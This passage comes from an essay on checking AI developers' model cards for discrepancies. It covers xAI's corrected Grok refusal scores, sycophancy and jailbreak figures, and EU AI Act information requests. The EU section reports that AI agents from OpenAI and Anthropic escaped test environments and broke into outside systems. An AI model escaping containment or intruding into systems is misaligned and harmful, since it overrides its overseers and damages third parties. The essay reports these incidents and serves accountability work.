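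| Gemini 2.5 Pro cards of April 16 and May 9, 2025 | Different safety scores but no contradiction, because Google revised its tests |
| GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 | No contradiction, because the harnesses differ |

The test also needs many ordinary documents with no known discrepancies, so that discrepancies are about as rare as in practice. For disputed cases such as GPT-5.3-Codex, the correct answer should be "disputed", since no one has established whether OpenAI broke its promise.

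The biggest difficulty in testing these tools is that many language models were probably trained on news coverage of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a model could answer "Google published the card late" without comparing any dates, and its score would then not show how well it would handle a new episode. Removing Fortune's article from the documents wouldn't be enough, because the model may have learned its contents in training.

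A simple first check is to ask each question without the documents. If the model answers correctly, a correct answer with the documents is little evidence that it used them. The two Gemini items with different cut-off dates provide another check. A model that relies on memory might answer that the card was 22 days late even when the documents stop on April 10, before the card existed.

A stronger check is to edit the documents so that the remembered answer is wrong. For example, the testers could change the date of Google's first card to March 25, the day of the release. A tool that still reports a late card is answering from memory. They could also create a new discrepancy by changing which checkpoint a developer says it tested. *Coverage Under Contradiction* is a precedent for this method and acknowledges two weaknesses that the testers should avoid. It didn't directly verify that its edits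 conflicted with what the models had learned. The questions without documents would help to establish this. It also made the edits independently, so some may have created further contradictions by accident. If the testers change the date of Google's card, they also have to change it in the press reports and archive records.

Recent episodes are also useful if they happened after the model's training data ends. They need no editing, but they are only usable for a while, since later models will learn about them. Testers also have to remove any article that already points out the discrepancy. If the test needs a spokesperson's statement from such an article, they can keep the statement and its date and cut the reporter's conclusions.

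A flag should count as correct only if the tool shows all the passages needed to verify it. Results should be reported separately for missing documents, late documents, mismatched versions, conflicting results and broken promises, because a tool could be good at subtracting dates and bad at matching checkpoints. Some unexpected flags may be real discrepancies that nobody had noticed, so two people should judge them independently, without knowing whether a flag came from the tool or from a person. Human checkers with the same documents and a time limit would provide a baseline.

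The test's results would be imprecise because few episodes are known. If a tool found 16 of 20 discrepancies, its measured recall would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 58% to 92%. Using several edited versions of each episode would add items, though versions of the same episode aren't fully independent. Running the tool several times on the same documents would show how much its answers vary by chance.

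## From an automated flag to a confirmed finding

Even a good tool raises many false flags, so a person has to check every flag before publishing it. The best way to check a flag is to try to prove it wrong.

Abraham and Bucknall fixed the rules for their scorecard of AI providers before they started, and tied each score to a dated source and passage. When every company scored zero on a criterion, they tried to disprove that result. They recorded near misses but gave no credit for them. Where they could neither inspect a service nor find documents about it, they entered "unknown".

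A checker can handle a single flag in much the same way:

1. Open both originals and read the text around each quoted passage, including the footnotes.
2. Confirm the date of each document and the exact model version it covers.
3. Search for a correction or a later document, including under other titles and in web archives.
4. List the innocent explanations, such as a different test setting, a rounded number or a renamed model.
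5. Send the developer the two passages and a specific question, with a reasonable deadline.
6. Save copies of the files, and record the passages, the access dates, the explanations considered and any reply.

Asking the developer can reveal a lot. Wan and colleagues report that when companies were asked for reports for the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, they published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. If a developer doesn't reply, the checker should record "no reply by [date]" and not treat the silence as an admission.

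The record should also explain the judgement, so that readers who disagree can see exactly where they do. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* is a good example because it puts the company's disclosure, the source links and the reviewers' reasoning together. In one entry, the reviewers explain that DeepSeek clarified how it acquired data for its V3 model but left it unclear whether some of the data came from web crawling or existing public datasets.

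### The error that xAI corrected

A tool that compares two of xAI's model cards might flag a serious decline in safety. In August 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0% of harmful requests. In November, it reported 7% on the same internal test for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering and 5% for the version that doesn't.

In the August card, xAI described thousands of harmful queries in six languages: English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. But in November it wrote that its earlier results covered "only the English prompts" because of an error in the settings. It warned that the new multilingual results were "not directly comparable" with the old ones.

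The flag is therefore not good evidence of a decline. Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from the languages and how much from the model. If the test has the same number of prompts in each language, and Grok 4.1 still refuses nearly everything in English, it would answer about 8% of harmful requests in the other five languages. Weaker refusals outside English could then explain the whole gap, though this is only a guess.

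The check confirms a different discrepancy. xAI's August description of its results was wrong, and xAI corrected the error in a card dated 89 days later. xAI deserves credit for disclosing a mistake that outsiders would have struggled to find.

The correction is incomplete, though. xAI did not give a multilingual score for Grok 4 in the November card, so the 0% has no corrected replacement. It also referred to "previous model cards" without listing the affected results. The August jailbreak scores may have the same problem, because xAI tested jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards) on the same set of queries. Copies of the August card saved before November would not mention the error.

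The same two cards could produce other flags. xAI wrote in November that training had reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes, but its table shows a sycophancy rate of 7% for Grok 4 and 19% to 23% for Grok 4.1. The claim and the table can both be right if xAI was comparing Grok 4.1 before and after the training. It didn't publish the earlier score, so the next step is to ask for it. Grok 4's win rate in a persuasion game is 12% in one card and 13% in the other. A rerun could easily account for one percentage point, so that flag probably isn't worth pursuing.

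### What a missing document proves

If a careful search finds no safety report, the checker has shown that outsiders could not find one on that date, but not that the developer ran no tests. Abraham and Bucknall likewise caution that a low score on their scorecard is not evidence of misconduct.

How much silence reveals depends on the developer's habits. Let *s* be the probability that the developer skipped a test, before anyone looks for the results, and *p* the probability that it would publish the results if it ran the test. If the search finds nothing, then:

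probability that it skipped the test = s / (s + (1 − s) × (1 − p))

Suppose *s* is 10%. Finding nothing raises the probability to about 53% for a developer that publishes 90% of its results, but only to about 10.5% for one that publishes 5%. These numbers are made up, but they show why silence is a better reason to ask questions when the company usually publishes. They also show why one can infer little about testing from the fact that SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosures for most Chinese releases.

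To show that a developer didn't run a test, a checker needs evidence of what happened inside the company:

- **An admission.** xAI wrote in the Grok 4 card that it does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, which settles the matter for that card.
- **An outside tester's account.** A tester can confirm that it had no access before release, but it can't rule out tests by the developer or anyone else.
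- **Internal records or an employee's testimony.** The EU now has a confidential Whistleblower Tool for reporting suspected breaches of its AI Act, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.
- **A reply to a regulator.** This is stronger than a press statement if the law punishes false answers.

Even a confirmed lack of testing can have a good explanation. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that US law prohibits deliberately generating child sexual abuse imagery with AI. Developers therefore report testing related concepts that are legal, or avoiding such tests entirely. A model card's gap on this subject may reflect the law rather than negligence, though the developer could still explain it in a sentence.

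### Companies that publish more are easier to criticise

A developer that publishes a 200-page model card gives checkers far more claims to test than one that publishes a two-page card. Suppose the long card contains 1,000 claims, 1% of them wrong, and the short one contains 10 claims, 10% of them wrong. A perfect checker would find ten errors in the long card and one in the short card. A headline that reported only the number of errors would make the first developer look ten times worse, even though its card is more reliable.

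The company could respond by publishing less, or by replacing "0% of harmful requests in six languages" with "strong performance on refusals", which is too vague for anyone to contradict or learn much from.

There is evidence that disclosure can decline, but not that fear of contradiction is the cause. Average scores on the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the researchers had changed the indicators and the group of companies, so the scores aren't directly comparable. A clearer example is AI21 Labs, which disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

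One remedy is to score omissions, so that developers also lose points for what they leave out. The Future of Life Institute did this in its winter 2025 index, where it criticised Anthropic because its latest round of risk assessment had no human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. But an omission can have a good reason, such as the legal limits on testing for child abuse imagery or the need to keep security details secret. A scorer therefore needs separate entries for "not published", "not done" and "not applicable".

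Another remedy is a standard form. Abraham and Bucknall cite two proposals, STREAM for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities and Audit Cards for reporting the context of an evaluation. If a form had fixed fields for the model version, test date, languages and number of attempts, a checker could see at once if one was blank. xAI's mistake might also have come to light sooner if the company had been required to report the number of prompts in each language. But a company can fill a field with vague text, and no form can cover every new kind of test. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist stricter disclosure rules because of the cost, the exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility.

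Rankings could also give credit for corrections. Abraham and Bucknall mention xAI's correction favourably, but none of their 29 questions awards a point for correcting an error. A ranking that did so would have to avoid rewarding companies for making mistakes, or for fixing trivial ones while leaving serious ones alone. Full credit could require the developer to identify the old document, explain the error, give the corrected value and put a notice in the original file. xAI would get only partial credit by that standard.

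I would combine these remedies with a simpler rule that checkers report errors as a share of the claims checked and list important omissions beside the errors.

### Who can demand an answer

A confirmed discrepancy is useful to different people in different ways:

| Who | What they can do | Can they compel an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Question the company and publish the finding | No |
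| Campaigners | Publicise the finding and complain to a regulator | No |
| Legislators | Raise it in public and change the law | Some committees can, but individual members usually can't |
| Regulators | Demand documents, order changes and impose fines | Yes, within their legal powers |

Publicity may sometimes be enough to make a company act. xAI dated its Grok 4 card about five weeks after Nolan reported that there wasn't one, although the timing doesn't prove that her article was the cause. Campaigners and journalists also rely on each other. Drew reports in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the watchdog AI Lab Watch noticed that xAI had violated its new safety policy when it released Grok Code Fast 1. Drew's article brought the finding to a wider audience. The parliamentarians' letter to Google also relied on publicity, since its signatories had no power to make the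 company reply.

Regulators can go further. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the law, as published on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, an information request to a provider of a general-purpose model must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider "shall supply the information requested" and remains responsible for the reply even if its lawyers write it.

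### The Commission's first information requests

The Commission used this power within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to August 29, 2026. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* instead counts more than 30 companies across both sets, so it is unclear how many received the safety questions. The Commission didn't name any of the companies.

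The requests followed a series of security incidents, and there is no public sign that a discrepancy in a model card prompted them. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments so it wouldn't have to rely on developers' accounts.

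In October, Constantin (2026) wrote in *AI must remain under human direction* that the AI Office was "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin attributed this to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), so the two articles count as one source. Whether the claim is right depends on what "investigating" means, because the Commission was asking questions but had not announced a formal investigation.

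On November 6, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported from a meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. She said companies had answered the first requests, and the Commission now wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Journalists can therefore still alert a regulator to new cases, even when the law requires companies to report them.

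In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* dates those replies to November 24. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or a fine in this case.

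There may also be a dispute over whether the law applies, since the AI Act has exemptions for research and the incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the Commission establishes a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published the replies. A regulator can therefore get an answer that outsiders can't compare with the model cards.

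### The cost of a false accusation

A false accusation can damage a company's reputation and take up its safety staff's time. It also hurts the accuser, because the company can cite the mistake when it responds to later, better-founded criticism. And if developers learn that publishing details leads to unfair headlines, they have another reason to publish less.

TIME's mistaken statement about Grok 4's safety report shows how easily such errors happen. Searching for xAI's model card would probably have revealed the mistake.

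AI tools could make such errors much more common. Someone who published every flag from a tool as accurate as CLAIRE was on Wikipedia would make a false accusation about half the time. The accusations would probably be fluent and specific, which makes them harder to dismiss at a glance. Other websites might repeat them, and the next tool could then count the copies as independent confirmation. Sending unchecked flags to developers or to the EU's Complaint Tool can also do harm, because a program can write hundreds of complaints in the time it takes a person to assess one.

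Unchecked flags should therefore stay private, and a named person should take responsibility for each one that becomes public. The wording should claim no more than the evidence supports:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A thorough search found no report | "We found no published safety report as of this date." |
| Reliable records give both dates | "The company published its report 22 days after release." |
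| Two statements conflict, and the company hasn't replied | "These statements conflict, and the company had not explained why by our deadline." |
| The developer admits that it ran no test | "The company says that it did not run this test." |
| A court or regulator has ruled | "The regulator found that the company broke the law." |

If the finding still turns out to be wrong, the checker should put a dated correction on the original accusation, where people who follow an old link will see it.
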